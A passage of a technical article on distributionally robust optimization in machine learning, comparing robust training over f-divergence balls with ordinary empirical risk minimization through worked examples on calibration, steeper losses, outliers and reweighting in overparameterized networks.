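Work on alpha-loss, a family of loss functions, derives the same formula without an adversary. *On the alpha-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model* (2020) shows that the unique minimizer of the expected alpha-loss is the true label distribution raised to the power α and rescaled. KL-DRO with log loss has the same minimizer when α = λ/(1+λ). This α is always below 1, the range where alpha-loss puts more weight on improbable outcomes. *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) gives the optimal score as α times the true log-odds, so the two always have the same sign.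 *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) shows that the loss is classification-calibrated for every α above 0. At λ = 1, α is one half and the transformed logistic loss is 1 + exp(−y·g(x)), which is the exponential loss plus a constant.

### Thresholds other than one half

The tempering is harmless if the user acts on the more probable label. Suppose instead that a hospital starts a risky treatment only when the probability of pneumonia is at least 0.8, because treating a healthy patient does four times as much harm as leaving a sick one untreated. For a patient with a true probability of 0.9, the hospital would treat under the ordinary model, with an expected harm of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The robust model with λ = 1 outputs 0.75, so the hospital would wait, with an expected harm of 0.9.

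At an even split, the two labels have the same loss, so the adversary gives them the same weight. At a fitted probability of 0.8, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61. With λ = 1, the weights are in a ratio of 1 to 4, so the true odds must be 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 before the output reaches 0.8. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Scott that, for convex losses, whether a surrogate finds the right decisions at unequal error costs depends on the slopes of the two label losses at the decision point. Robust training changes the ratio of those slopes everywhere except at an even split.

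So for unequal costs, DRO with log loss gives a different decision rule, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. That rule is right for the worst-case distribution, under which this patient's probability is 0.75. Whether it is better depends on whether such a shift happens. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) deliberately uses robust training to get conservative estimates when inferring unknown parameters from data. But if a diagnostic tool's patients still come from p, the conservative estimates from DRO are wrong. A user who knows λ can correct them by raising the fitted probabilities to the power (1+λ)/λ and rescaling them.

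### When a linear model is enough

No real model class contains all functions, but with Kullback-Leibler divergence and log loss the theorem's conclusion also holds for much smaller classes. Suppose the true log-odds are linear, say 2x − 1 for a single measurement x, so that logistic regression is well-specified. The best robust score over all functions is λ/(1+λ) times the log-odds. For λ = 1 that is x − 0.5, which is linear, so it is also the best robust score among linear functions. The ERM and DRO classifiers both change their prediction at x = 0.5, because DRO only shrinks the slope and the intercept by the same factor. The point where the predicted probability reaches 0.8 does move, from x = 1.19 to x = 1.89. The two classifiers' predictions also coincide for softmax regression when the true log-probabilities are linear.

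This depends on a match between the divergence and the loss. The exponential in the Kullback-Leibler formula cancels the logarithm in log loss, and other pairs have no such cancellation. With Pearson's divergence, φ is the square of the loss above some threshold τ, and losses below τ count for nothing. For log loss, setting the derivative to zero shows that the best score g satisfies

true log-odds = g + log[ (log(1 + exp(g)) − τ) / (log(1 + exp(−g)) − τ) ].

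With τ = 0.2, true log-odds of 1.54, 3.29 and 5.64 give scores of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.4, and no score exceeds 1.51. The score curve crosses zero where the log-odds do, so the unrestricted robust classifier still makes the Bayes decisions. But a linear model cannot match a curve that levels off, and when the inputs lie unevenly around the boundary, the best straight line can cross zero somewhere else. A class that is well-specified for ERM can therefore be misspecified for DRO, and agreement is guaranteed only if the class contains both the line and the curve.

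Misspecification can hurt ERM as well. Ben-David and co-authors showed in 2012 that, among linear classifiers for two labels, the minimizer of a convex surrogate can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 1 even when another classifier in the class has an error rate arbitrarily close to 0 (cited by Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025, in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*). In such a class, calibration gives no guarantee for either method. Newer theory, presented in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), replaces calibration with bounds for a particular class H.

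### The ceiling of the training loss

Theorem 1 weakens once the worst-case error rate reaches 1. The surrogate also has a maximum value, which it can reach at a much smaller radius.

Suppose that every image has the 70-to-30 split and the Kullback-Leibler radius is 0.5. A distribution with a 50-to-50 split is only 0.087 away from p, well inside the ball. If the model gives "pneumonia" any positive score, the adversary can make "clear" the more common label, and the expected logistic loss rises above log 2, about 0.69. A negative score gives an even higher worst-case loss. A score of zero gives a loss of exactly log 2 under every distribution, so it is the unique robust optimum. The robust model therefore outputs 50% for every image, while the ordinary model correctly favours pneumonia.

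This is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, though only because of a tie. The proof assumes that when the solution's prediction is not the Bayes label, some other label is strictly more probable under q*, but here the two labels are equally probable. Hu and colleagues remark that with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, every solution agrees with the Bayes classifier almost everywhere under p. They derive this from the formula that makes each weight proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), with γ chosen so that the divergence equals the radius. When all losses are equal, every weight is 1 and the divergence is 0 whatever γ is, so no γ meets that condition.

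In the dual formula, the ceiling is the case λ = 0, where the tempering exponent is zero. Write π(x) for the probability of pneumonia given the image. Expanding the Kullback-Leibler objective around λ = 0 shows that the robust optimum is an even split at every image as soon as

δ ≥ −log E[ 2·sqrt(π(x)(1 − π(x))) ].

For images that are all 90 to 10, this gives 0.511, as in the last row of the table above. If all were 85 to 15, it would be 0.337, below the 0.5 that Hu and colleagues used in their experiments. If half were 99 to 1 and half 70 to 30, it would be 0.584. Clear images raise the ceiling, so how close a real dataset comes to it depends on how the dataset's ambiguity is spread over the inputs.

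Below the ceiling, a stronger result than the theorem holds, at least for two labels. Suppose the loss is logistic, the ball is Kullback-Leibler, Pearson or CVaR, and the lowest worst-case risk is below log 2. Then the slope of φ at a loss of log 2 is positive, so at an image where one label is more probable, the average of φ(ℓ) falls as the score moves from zero towards that label. Every robust solution therefore makes the Bayes decision at almost every image.

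### Inputs that get no weight

The first part of Theorem 2 covers only inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives some probability. With Pearson's divergence or CVaR, the adversary may give zero weight to every label of an easy input, so the scores for that input do not affect the worst-case risk.

With two labels, if the worst-case risk is below log 2, the Bayes label gets positive weight whenever the score is on the wrong side. The worst-case risk is an average of losses above the threshold τ, so τ is also below log 2. A score on the wrong side gives the Bayes label a loss above log 2, and therefore above τ.

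With more than two labels, a robust optimum can have a higher error rate than the Bayes classifier. Suppose half of a set of scanned digits are clear and the other half are so smudged that all ten digits are equally likely. With a Pearson radius of 1, the adversary can give the smudged images a weight of 2 and the clear ones a weight of 0. The best possible loss on a smudged image is log 10, about 2.30, so no model has a worst-case risk below that. Consider a model that outputs even probabilities for the smudged digits and, for each clear digit, gives 0.2 to the right answer and 0.8 to a wrong one. Its loss on the clear digits is 1.61, which is below 2.30, so its worst-case risk is also log 10 and it is a robust optimum. But it misreads every clear digit, so its total error rate is 95%, compared with 45% for the Bayes classifier.

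Where the adversary puts no weight, Hu and colleagues set the scores as ERM would. This doesn't raise the worst-case risk, and it yields the solution in the second part of the theorem, but other solutions have the same worst-case risk. A Kullback-Leibler ball normally avoids the problem because the adversary's weights are positive everywhere. At a radius of log 2 (about 0.69) or more, however, this adversary can also move all the probability to the smudged half.

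### CVaR, whose f has no derivative at the cap

Theorem 2 does not cover CVaR because CVaR's f jumps from 0 to infinity at 1/α and has no derivative there. The dual formula still applies, with f*(s) = max(s, 0)/α. For two labels and log loss, the learner's optimal fitted probability for the more probable label at each image is the smaller of the true probability and exp(−η). If exp(−η) = 0.8, a true probability of 0.7 is fitted as 0.7, and a true probability of 0.9 is fitted as 0.8.

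CVaR thus caps the predicted probabilities on confident images and leaves those on ambiguous images unchanged, while the Kullback-Leibler ball shrinks the log-odds of both by the same factor. When the label probabilities are 90 to 10 for every image, the cap is 0.8 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.2 or below, the cap is 0.5, and the model again gives both classes equal probability. As with Pearson's divergence, the scores are a nonlinear function of the log-odds, which a linear model cannot represent.

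### From the population to a sample

Theorem 2 compares the two methods when p is known. With a finite sample and an unrestricted class, the theorem has little content. If no two training images are identical, the most probable label at each image is the observed one, both methods can fit it, and neither objective constrains the predictions on other images. The theorem is informative only when the class is small enough to learn from the sample and large enough to contain the robust solution.

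Hu and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that ERM and DRO behave similarly as the sample grows. In a footnote they call it an open problem whether DRO on a sample with a fixed radius approaches DRO on the population. Duchi and Namkoong answer this for Cressie-Read divergences with k above 1 by proving convergence rates. Their finite-sample guarantees don't cover k = 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where the relation between the ERM and DRO classifiers is simplest. When k = 1, the worst-case risk is finite only if the loss has exponential moments, a stricter condition than the finite power moments that suffice for larger k.

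### Whether DRO "collapses to ERM"

Hanselle and colleagues say Hu and colleagues show that f-divergence DRO with an unstructured set "collapses to ERM under classification losses". For the 0-1 loss, this is close to Theorem 1, apart from the ties at the ceiling. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the summary is too strong. The proof shows that some robust solution makes the same decisions as ERM when the class is unrestricted and p is known. The probabilities differ, and so do decisions at any threshold other than one half. In a restricted class, the robust solution minimizes a steeper loss instead of the original one. Le and colleagues describe the theorem more carefully, saying that under suitable assumptions some minimizer of the worst-case surrogate risk over all measurable scoring functions also minimizes the classification error under the reference distribution.

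Le and colleagues also distinguish agreeing at the optimum from ranking models. A calibrated loss can rank a worse classifier above a better one when neither is optimal. They prove that average loss orders every pair of classifiers as the error rate does only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. The same condition applies to worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball, and cross-entropy fails it. They prove that, for cross-entropy and similar losses, a classifier with a worst-case error rate near 1 can have a lower worst-case surrogate risk than one with a worst-case error rate of 0. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two criteria rank in opposite orders. Theorem 1 concerns ranking, and Theorem 2 gives no corresponding result.

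Other recent consistency results concern different robust problems. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies surrogates for classifiers whose inputs an attacker can perturb. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) proposes a robust surrogate for models whose predictions feed into an optimization problem, and proves that minimizing it also minimizes the true loss with very high probability. Both papers, like the older theory, treat agreement with the optimal decision as desirable. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018), which develops another minimax method, calls behaviour under these ideal conditions a "useful theoretical validation". Hu and colleagues proved a result of the same kind that year, but considered it a weakness of the method they studied.

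## Theory for restricted models and finite samples: robust training as ordinary training with a steeper loss

In the practical case of a restricted model and a finite sample, Theorem 3 of Hu and colleagues shows that robust training amounts to ordinary training on the same sample with a steeper loss.

### Moving the adversary's weights into the loss

A loss is steeper than ℓ if its slope, as a function of the score, equals

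h(ℓ) × (slope of ℓ)

for some function h that is never negative, never decreases and is not constant. Compared with ℓ, a steeper loss therefore puts more emphasis on examples where ℓ is already large. For example, let m = y·g(x) be the margin, which is positive when the predicted label is right. The logistic loss has slope −exp(−m)/(1 + exp(−m)). With h(ℓ) = exp(ℓ), which equals 1 + exp(−m), the product is −exp(−m), the slope of the exponential loss. The exponential loss is therefore steeper than the logistic.

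Theorem 3 concerns models with one real-valued score, which covers two-label classification and regression. Let θ* be a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of finite-sample DRO with a differentiable loss ℓ. Then θ* is also a stationary point of ERM on the same examples, equally weighted, with some loss steeper than ℓ. The model can be a deep network. If ℓ is convex and the score is linear in the parameters, both problems are convex, and θ* is a global minimum of both.

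The proof starts from the gradient of the worst-case risk. By Danskin's theorem, this is the gradient of the weighted average loss with the worst-case weights rᵢ held fixed, so at θ*

(1/N) · Σ rᵢ · (slope of ℓ at example i) · ∇g(xᵢ) = 0.

In the worst case, an example with a higher loss never gets a smaller weight. If example j had a lower loss than example k but a larger weight, swapping the two weights would raise the weighted loss without changing the average weight or the divergence, so the original weights could not have been the worst case. Because f is convex, examples with equal losses can be given equal weights. The weights can therefore be written as a single non-decreasing function r(ℓ) of the loss. If we define a new loss whose slope is r(ℓ) times the slope of ℓ, the equation above is the stationarity condition for ERM with the new loss.

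The divergence determines the shape of r. In the table, λ and τ are the multiplier and the threshold from the dual formula. The last column gives the weight, under the logistic loss, of an example whose score is on the wrong side by 5, relative to one with a score of 0.

| Ball | Weight r(ℓ) | Steeper loss, up to a constant factor | Relative weight at 5 on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, λ = 1 | proportional to exp(ℓ/λ) | exp(ℓ/λ) | 75 |
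| Pearson, τ = 0.2 | proportional to max(0, ℓ − τ) | max(0, ℓ − τ)² | 9.7 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | 1/α above τ, 0 below | max(0, ℓ − τ) | 1 |

CVaR does not favour very bad examples over moderately bad ones. It only ignores the easy ones.

Steepening also usually preserves calibration (Lemma 1). Suppose ℓ is a convex, classification-calibrated function of the margin. Where ℓ falls with the margin, its negative slope moves towards zero as the margin grows, and h(ℓ) shrinks. Their product, which is the slope of the steeper loss, therefore also moves towards zero, so the steeper loss is convex. Bartlett and co-authors showed in 2006 that a convex margin loss is calibrated exactly when its slope at zero is negative. The steeper loss has a negative slope there if h is positive at ℓ(0), which is log 2 for the logistic loss. This always holds for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which makes every weight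 positive, but it fails for CVaR and Pearson when the threshold τ is above log 2.

The definition allows h to be zero over a range of losses. If we choose an h that is zero up to the largest training loss, any parameter vector is a stationary point of ERM with the resulting steeper loss. The theorem is therefore informative only for the h in the proof, whose values average 1 over the training examples. The proof also gives tied examples equal weights. When the worst-case weights are not unique, as can happen with CVaR, these may not be the weights that make the gradient zero. Allowing the steeper loss to have a kink at the tie, with a different slope for each example there, fixes this.

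The dual formula gives a stronger result for global optima, even if the model is a non-convex network. If λ is positive and both λ and η are fixed at their values for a robust solution, then that solution minimizes the average of the transformed loss φ(ℓ), and every other minimizer of that average is also a robust solution.

### An outlier that the steeper loss follows

Hu and colleagues conclude from Theorem 3 and Lemma 1 that finite-sample DRO, like ERM, "will try to give a classifier optimal for the training distribution". But calibration guarantees the best decisions only when the model class is unrestricted. In a restricted class, two calibrated losses can produce very different classifiers from the same data, as a small example shows.

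Let the score be x + b, where only b is learned. There are nine positives at x = 2, ten negatives at x = −2, and one positive at x = −5, which may be a labelling mistake. Logistic ERM gives b ≈ 0.43, which misclassifies only the positive at x = −5.

Now train with a Kullback-Leibler ball whose radius makes λ = 1. The steeper loss is then the exponential loss, and the learner minimizes

9·exp(−2 − b) + exp(5 − b) + 10·exp(b − 2).

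Setting the derivative to zero gives exp(2b) = (9 + exp(7))/10 ≈ 110.6, so b ≈ 2.35. The negatives now score 0.35, which is on the wrong side, and the outlier's score is still negative, so the classifier makes 11 errors in 20.

| | Logistic ERM | Kullback-Leibler DRO |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.43 | 2.35 |
| Average logistic loss | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Worst-case logistic loss, δ = 0.41 | 1.64 | 1.29 |
| Errors on the training data | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
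| Worst-case error rate, δ = 0.41 | 34% | 95% |

The worst-case weights at the solution are 0.42 for each ordinary positive, 1 for each negative and 6.24 for the outlier. Their divergence, about 0.41, is the radius. DRO lowers the worst-case logistic loss from 1.64 to 1.29, but its worst-case error rate is far higher than that of ordinary training, because its ordinary error rate is higher.

The slopes of the two losses explain the change. At b = 0, the outlier pulls b upwards with a force of 0.99 under the logistic loss, where the force never exceeds 1, and 148 under the exponential loss. Each negative pulls b downwards with a force of about 0.12 and 0.14 respectively. Under the exponential loss, the ten negatives do not balance the outlier until b exceeds 2.

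This result doesn't require a finely tuned radius. The negatives change sides at a radius of about 0.24, and there are still 11 errors at 0.5, the radius Hu and colleagues used in their experiments. The result does depend on the divergence. With CVaR at α = 0.5, the solution is b = 0 and only the outlier is misclassified. At α = 0.1, b is 3.5 and there are again 11 errors. τ is then about 1.70, well above log 2, so the condition in Lemma 1 fails.

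The result also depends on fixing the slope at 1. If the model can learn both the slope and b, logistic ERM gives a slope of about 0.99, so fixing it at 1 barely raises the loss. Kullback-Leibler DRO with λ = 1 lowers the slope to 0.35, with b ≈ 0.37, and misclassifies only the outlier. This λ now corresponds to a radius of only 0.07. At the original radius of 0.41, the robust model has zero slope and zero b, so it gives every example a probability of 50%, because the ball contains a reweighting of the data under which no line has a lower loss than that constant.

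The example also shows that the steeper loss can't be written down before solving the robust problem. If we fix the slope again and move the outlier to x = 2 with the other positives, ERM and DRO both give b = 0 by symmetry, and every example has the same loss. At the same radius of 0.41, λ is now 0 instead of 1, so correcting one example out of twenty has replaced the exponential loss with a rule that minimizes the largest loss. Conversely, ERM with a fixed exponential loss solves DRO with a radius that changes with the data.

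For regression, by contrast, the same theorem implies that a steeper loss can make the model robust in the measure the user cares about, if the user trains and tests on squared error. Hu and colleagues warn, however, that the steeper loss also makes regression very sensitive to outliers, so users must check for them first. They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it adds this sensitivity without protecting the error rate.

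### The same loss on reweighted data

We can also leave the worst-case weights on the data instead of moving them into the loss. *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) studies DRO this way for general sets of distributions, such as a list of identified subpopulations. Theorem 1 assumes finitely many distributions P₁ to P_K whose expected losses are differentiable in the parameters. If w* is a local minimum of the largest of the K expected losses, some mixture of the K distributions has an expected loss with zero gradient at w*.

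If no weighted average of the K gradients at w* were zero, some direction would lower all K expected losses at once. Moving that way would lower the worst of them, so w* would not be a local minimum. Some weighted average must therefore be zero, and its weights are the proportions of the mixture.

Theorem 2 extends this to infinite sets under two conditions. The set must be tight, meaning that a single bounded region contains almost all the probability of every distribution in the set. The loss must also have a bounded, continuous gradient that changes at a limited rate near w*. A finite-sample f-divergence ball is always tight because its distributions put all their probability on the N training examples. The ball is also convex, so it contains the mixture. In the outlier example, the mixture gives the outlier 31% of the probability, the other positives 19% and the negatives 50%. Logistic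 ERM on data with these proportions gives the same b ≈ 2.35 as DRO.

This claim differs from the coincidence of DRO and ERM on the original data, where the outlier has 5% of the probability and ERM gives b ≈ 0.43. On the reweighted mixture, the robust classifier has a lower logistic loss than the ERM classifier from the original data, but its error rate is 81%, compared with 31% for the ERM classifier.

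When the loss is convex in the parameters, a stationary point of the mixture is a global minimum, so the solutions of the two problems correspond. Without convexity, this can fail. Słowik and Bottou take two loss curves, tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), each with a small multiple of w² added. Their pointwise maximum is lowest at w = 0, but the equal mixture has a local maximum there, so ordinary training on the mixture would move away from the robust solution. They suspect this is rare in large networks but say the claim needs more evidence.

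Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse for calibrated DRO, which subtracts a constant from each distribution's loss before taking the maximum. Any local minimum of a mixture's expected loss is a local minimum of calibrated DRO if each constant equals the corresponding distribution's loss at the minimum. Since the training distribution is in the ball, the ERM solution also solves some calibrated DRO problem. Robust training can therefore produce many different models depending on the constants, and they argue that people often overlook this choice.

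Their illustration with two known groups shows how much the mixture can matter. A linear support vector machine trained by ERM correctly classifies 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while the same model trained by DRO over the two groups gets 83% and 82%. This form of DRO reweights all examples in a group together, whereas DRO with an f-divergence ball over individual examples can put its weight on a single outlier.

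### The case for a shrinking radius

In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) use a ball whose radius shrinks as ρ/n, where n is the sample size, and aim for a low ordinary risk. They note that ERM treats all training averages as equally reliable. A model whose loss varies a lot between examples has a less certain average, so it is more likely to look good by luck.

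With the chi-square divergence that includes a factor of one half, they show that the worst-case risk is usually

average loss + sqrt(2ρ · variance of the loss / n).

The increase in risk is the sum, over examples, of the change in each example's weight times the deviation of its loss from the mean. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest when the changes are proportional to the deviations, which gives the square root. The formula is exact if none of the resulting weights is negative, which holds with high probability for losses in a bounded range once n is large relative to the inverse of the variance. Kuhn and colleagues show that a mean-plus-standard-deviation expression of this kind is an upper bound at any radius, and that many other smooth f-divergences behave similarly when the radius is small.

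Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an average of 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ρ = 3 and 1,000 examples, the robust objective is 0.339 for the first and 0.318 for the second, so DRO picks the second while ERM picks the first. Beyond about 9,600 examples, DRO also picks the first. With a radius that shrinks as the sample grows, this eventual agreement with ERM is intended.

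Minimizing the formula directly is hard because the standard deviation is generally not convex in the parameters, even if the loss is. The worst-case risk is always convex when the loss is, so DRO is a tractable replacement. For a loss between 0 and M and a linear model, Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with high probability, the robust solution has an ordinary risk of at most

minimum over θ of [ R(θ) + 2·sqrt(2ρ · Var(θ)/n) ] + 11Mρ/n,

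where Var(θ) is the variance of the loss. For a model with d parameters, ρ must grow roughly as d·log n for the probability to be high. A typical bound for ERM has M times the risk of the best model in place of the variance, and the variance can be much smaller. In one example, which they describe as somewhat contrived, the excess risk of DRO falls as log n/n while that of ERM falls only as 1/√n. On the other hand, when the model is correctly specified, the robust method adds a bias of order sqrt(ρ/n) to the estimated parameters.

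Under the 0-1 loss, the variance penalty cannot change the ranking of classifiers on a given sample, so the benefit for classification must come through the surrogate loss.

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give another argument for using DRO to guard against sampling error. An optimizer who picks the decision with the lowest estimated cost tends to underestimate its true cost. They therefore require the probability of underestimating any decision's cost to fall at least as fast as exp(−rN), for a chosen rate r. If the data can take only finitely many values, the worst-case cost over a Kullback-Leibler ball is the lowest estimate that meets this requirement among those satisfying a mild continuity condition. For data with infinitely many values, they give a counterexample in which the Kullback-Leibler estimate fails, and repair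 it by combining the divergence with a Wasserstein or similar distance. The result concerns how tightly DRO bounds a cost, which in classification is normally the surrogate loss.

### The case for a fixed radius

Duchi and Namkoong's clearest examples of a fixed radius protecting unlabelled subpopulations, in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance*, are estimation problems. Suppose 90% of a population has measurements centred on 0 and 10% on 10, with the same normal noise, and the model must predict one number for everyone under squared loss. ERM predicts 1, the overall mean. As α goes to 0, the CVaR prediction approaches 5, which minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, without using group labels. Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar result for linear regression with different coefficients in each group.

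Their classification experiments provide more mixed evidence. In a simulation, they train linear models with the hinge loss on 100 examples whose labels are wrong 10% of the time, and then rotate the true decision boundary. The robust models have a higher average hinge loss without a rotation and a lower one under a large rotation. But a model can lower its hinge loss on reversed labels by giving smaller scores, without making fewer mistakes.

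In a test on digit images, Duchi and Namkoong replace up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typewritten ones. They train a linear classifier on features from a neural network, using the chi-square divergence with ρ = 50. The training data don't mark which images are typewritten. The table gives the error rates on typewritten test digits.

| Typewritten share of training data | ERM | DRO |
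|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

On handwritten digits, DRO loses at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. In the last row, DRO's gain on typewritten digits lowers the error rate on the training mix by about 0.15 points, and its loss on handwritten digits raises it by at most 0.18. The two classifiers therefore have almost the same ordinary error rate, and Theorem 1 implies that their worst-case error rates are also close, and possibly both at the maximum. At this radius, an ordinary error rate of 1% is enough for the worst-case rate to reach that maximum. Yet the DRO classifier makes less than a third as many mistakes on typewritten digits.

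The improvement must then come from the steeper loss, which gives more weight to hard examples. Many of the hard examples here seem to belong to a real subpopulation that is common in the test set. In the outlier example, the hard example was a stray point, and fitting it ruined the classifier. Reweighting cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the loss. However, with no typewritten training images, DRO had a higher error rate than ERM on typewritten sixes (38.4% against 35.6%).

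A steeper loss can also improve overall accuracy. On a task with 120 dog breeds and 100 training images per breed, Duchi and Namkoong count a prediction as right if the true breed is among the model's top five. The robust classifiers are right on about 38% of test images, compared with 28% for ERM. On the hardest breed, they are right on 17%, compared with 3% for ERM. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that much of the overall gain comes from the regularizing effect of a relatively small radius, so this gain is weak evidence about robustness to a shift.

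Duchi and Namkoong regard the lack of guidance on choosing f and ρ as their method's most important limitation. One of their heuristics is to sort the training data into five groups by label value, hold out part of each group, and keep the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group. This reintroduces some structure, because the choice of robust model depends on the groups.

### Whether more data brings the two methods together

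For k above 1, Duchi and Namkoong answer Hu and colleagues' open question about a fixed radius with convergence rates that assume bounded losses and model classes of limited complexity. The rates don't require a convex loss, and matching lower bounds show that no other method can improve on them by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

Duchi and Namkoong also prove a more general convergence result, which covers the Kullback-Leibler divergence but gives no rate. It assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and that the expected loss grows without limit as the parameters do. The expected value of f* applied to the loss must also be finite near the optimum, which for Kullback-Leibler means the loss has a finite exponential moment. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the lowest worst-case risk on the sample converges to the lowest worst-case risk on the population,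 and the sample solutions approach the set of population solutions.

The answer to the open question is therefore yes for convex losses under these conditions. The result requires f to be finite for all large ratios, so it doesn't cover CVaR. If a linear model can separate the population perfectly, the expected logistic loss keeps falling as the parameters grow, so the growth condition also excludes logistic regression in that case unless the parameters are bounded. For non-convex models, Duchi and Namkoong note that a continuous loss and a closed, bounded parameter set can replace convexity, though finding the minimum may then be difficult.

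Even when DRO converges to the population robust solution, that solution can differ from the one ERM converges to. Suppose the twenty points in the outlier example are the whole population, so that 45% of future cases are positives at 2, 5% are positives at −5 and 50% are negatives at −2. As the sample grows, logistic ERM approaches b ≈ 0.43 and an error rate of 5%, while DRO with a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.41 approaches b ≈ 2.35 and an error rate of 55%. The unrestricted model of Theorem 2 could label all three kinds of case correctly, but a model whose only parameter is b cannot, however large the sample.

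## Theory of training dynamics: reweighting in networks that fit every example

In the outlier example, DRO and ERM disagreed because a model with one parameter could not fit all twenty points and had to favour some over others. A network with more parameters than training examples can usually bring the loss on every example to zero, or very close to it, where ERM and DRO have the same optimal parameters. Usually many parameter settings are optimal, and they can make different predictions on new inputs, so the outcome depends on which one the optimizer reaches. Researchers call an optimizer's tendency to reach particular solutions its implicit bias. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that, for a broad family of training methods, the weights on the examples have little or no effect on which solution the optimizer reaches.

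### Generalized reweighting

The family, called generalized reweighting, contains every method that gives each training example a weight at each step, with the weights adding up to 1, and then takes a gradient step on the weighted sum of the losses. The weights can stay fixed or change from step to step. ERM always gives each of the n examples weight 1/n. Importance weighting gives each of K known groups the same total weight, so an example in a group of size nₖ gets 1/(K·nₖ). In the hospital example, each of the 80 city images would get 1/160 and each of the 20 rural images 1/40.

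DRO is a reweighting method because its worst-case distribution on a finite sample is a set of weights on the training examples. Some implementations recompute the worst-case weights in each epoch and train the model with them. Others alternate between updating the model and updating the weights. Group DRO, which trains against the worst mix of known groups, takes the alternating approach. At each step it multiplies the weight of group k by exp(ν·Rₖ), where Rₖ is the group's current average loss and ν is a step size, and then rescales the weights.

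### One reachable solution in a linear model

Take a linear model θ·x with more parameters than examples, and train it with the squared loss. With learning rate a, the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − a · Σ qᵢ(t) · (θ(t)·xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ.

The factor multiplying xᵢ is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of each training input to θ. The total change θ(t) − θ(0) therefore stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their linear combinations, no matter how the weights qᵢ(t) change.

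If the n inputs are linearly independent, exactly one parameter change in that span fits every label, because a combination of the inputs has n coefficients and fitting the n labels gives n linear equations that determine them uniquely. Every method in the family that drives the training error to zero therefore converges to the same parameters (Theorem 1). These depend on the training data and the starting point, but not on the example weights.

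For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label −1, and start from θ = 0. The parameters (1, −1, 0) fit both labels. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) keeps the fit, because that vector is at right angles to both inputs, but gradient descent never moves in that direction. With equal weights, the first step is in the direction (0.5, −0.5, 0). With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it is in the direction (0.1, −0.9, −0.8), and later steps bring the model to (1, −1, 0).

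Theorem 2 shows that the training error reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight converges to a positive limit. With fixed weights, each step then multiplies the weighted loss by at most 1 − a·q*·s, where q* is the smallest weight and s is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the inputs. The weights thus affect how fast training converges but not its end point.

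Group DRO plausibly meets the condition on the weights, since its multiplier exp(ν·Rₖ) approaches 1 as the loss vanishes. If the losses shrink by a constant factor per step, the total change in the weights is finite. DRO over an f-divergence ball is less likely to meet the condition. Its worst-case weights depend on the relative sizes of the losses, so they may not settle as the losses shrink, and some can be zero under CVaR or Pearson's divergence. Theorem 1 still applies to the linear model if robust training drives the worst-case risk to zero. The ball contains the training distribution, so the ordinary risk never exceeds the worst-case risk and also goes to zero.

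Zhai and colleagues illustrate the result with six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, five zeros and a one. They train a linear model with 784 parameters by ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. All three training losses go to zero, and the parameter vectors converge to the same vector, which has a length of about 0.63. The group weights in group DRO also converge, as Theorem 2 requires. The experiment confirms the mathematics in a case that meets its assumptions, but it does not include DRO over an f-divergence ball, and six images cannot show how the models would perform on new data.

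### Why tying the weights together does not help

The span argument does not depend on how a method chooses its weights, so unlike the theorem for the 0-1 loss, it also applies when examples must share weights. In the hospital example, sharing weights within a site led DRO to choose classifier B over A, but only because both made mistakes on the training images. If a network fits all 100 X-rays, the training error is zero at both sites and therefore under any mix of them. Structured weights then lead to the same end point as unstructured ones.

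Even if the hospital group knows that 80% of its future patients will be rural and weights the training images to match, a linear model trained from the same starting point as ERM to fit every image will end at the ERM solution. The result also covers regression, where the earlier theorems allow DRO and ERM to differ. But it requires a particular optimizer and a model that fits every example, while the theorem for the 0-1 loss holds for any two classifiers, however they were obtained.

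### Extension to wide networks

For neural networks, Zhai and colleagues use the fact that the parameters of a very wide network barely move from their starting values during training. The network's output therefore stays close to a linear function of the change in the parameters, with the initial gradient ∇f(x) in place of the input x. The span argument applies to this linearized model. The proof must then show that the real network stays close to it throughout training, even when the example weights change.

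Theorem 4 covers fully connected networks trained with the squared loss. It assumes a smooth activation function, linearly independent initial gradients at the training inputs, example weights that converge to positive limits, a small learning rate and output-layer weights that start at zero. Then, with high probability over the random initialization, the eventual gap between the reweighted network and the ERM network at any test input of length at most 1 is of order (width)^(−1/4). Zhai and colleagues introduced the zero-initialization condition because they found a flaw in an earlier proof that wide networks behave like linear models.

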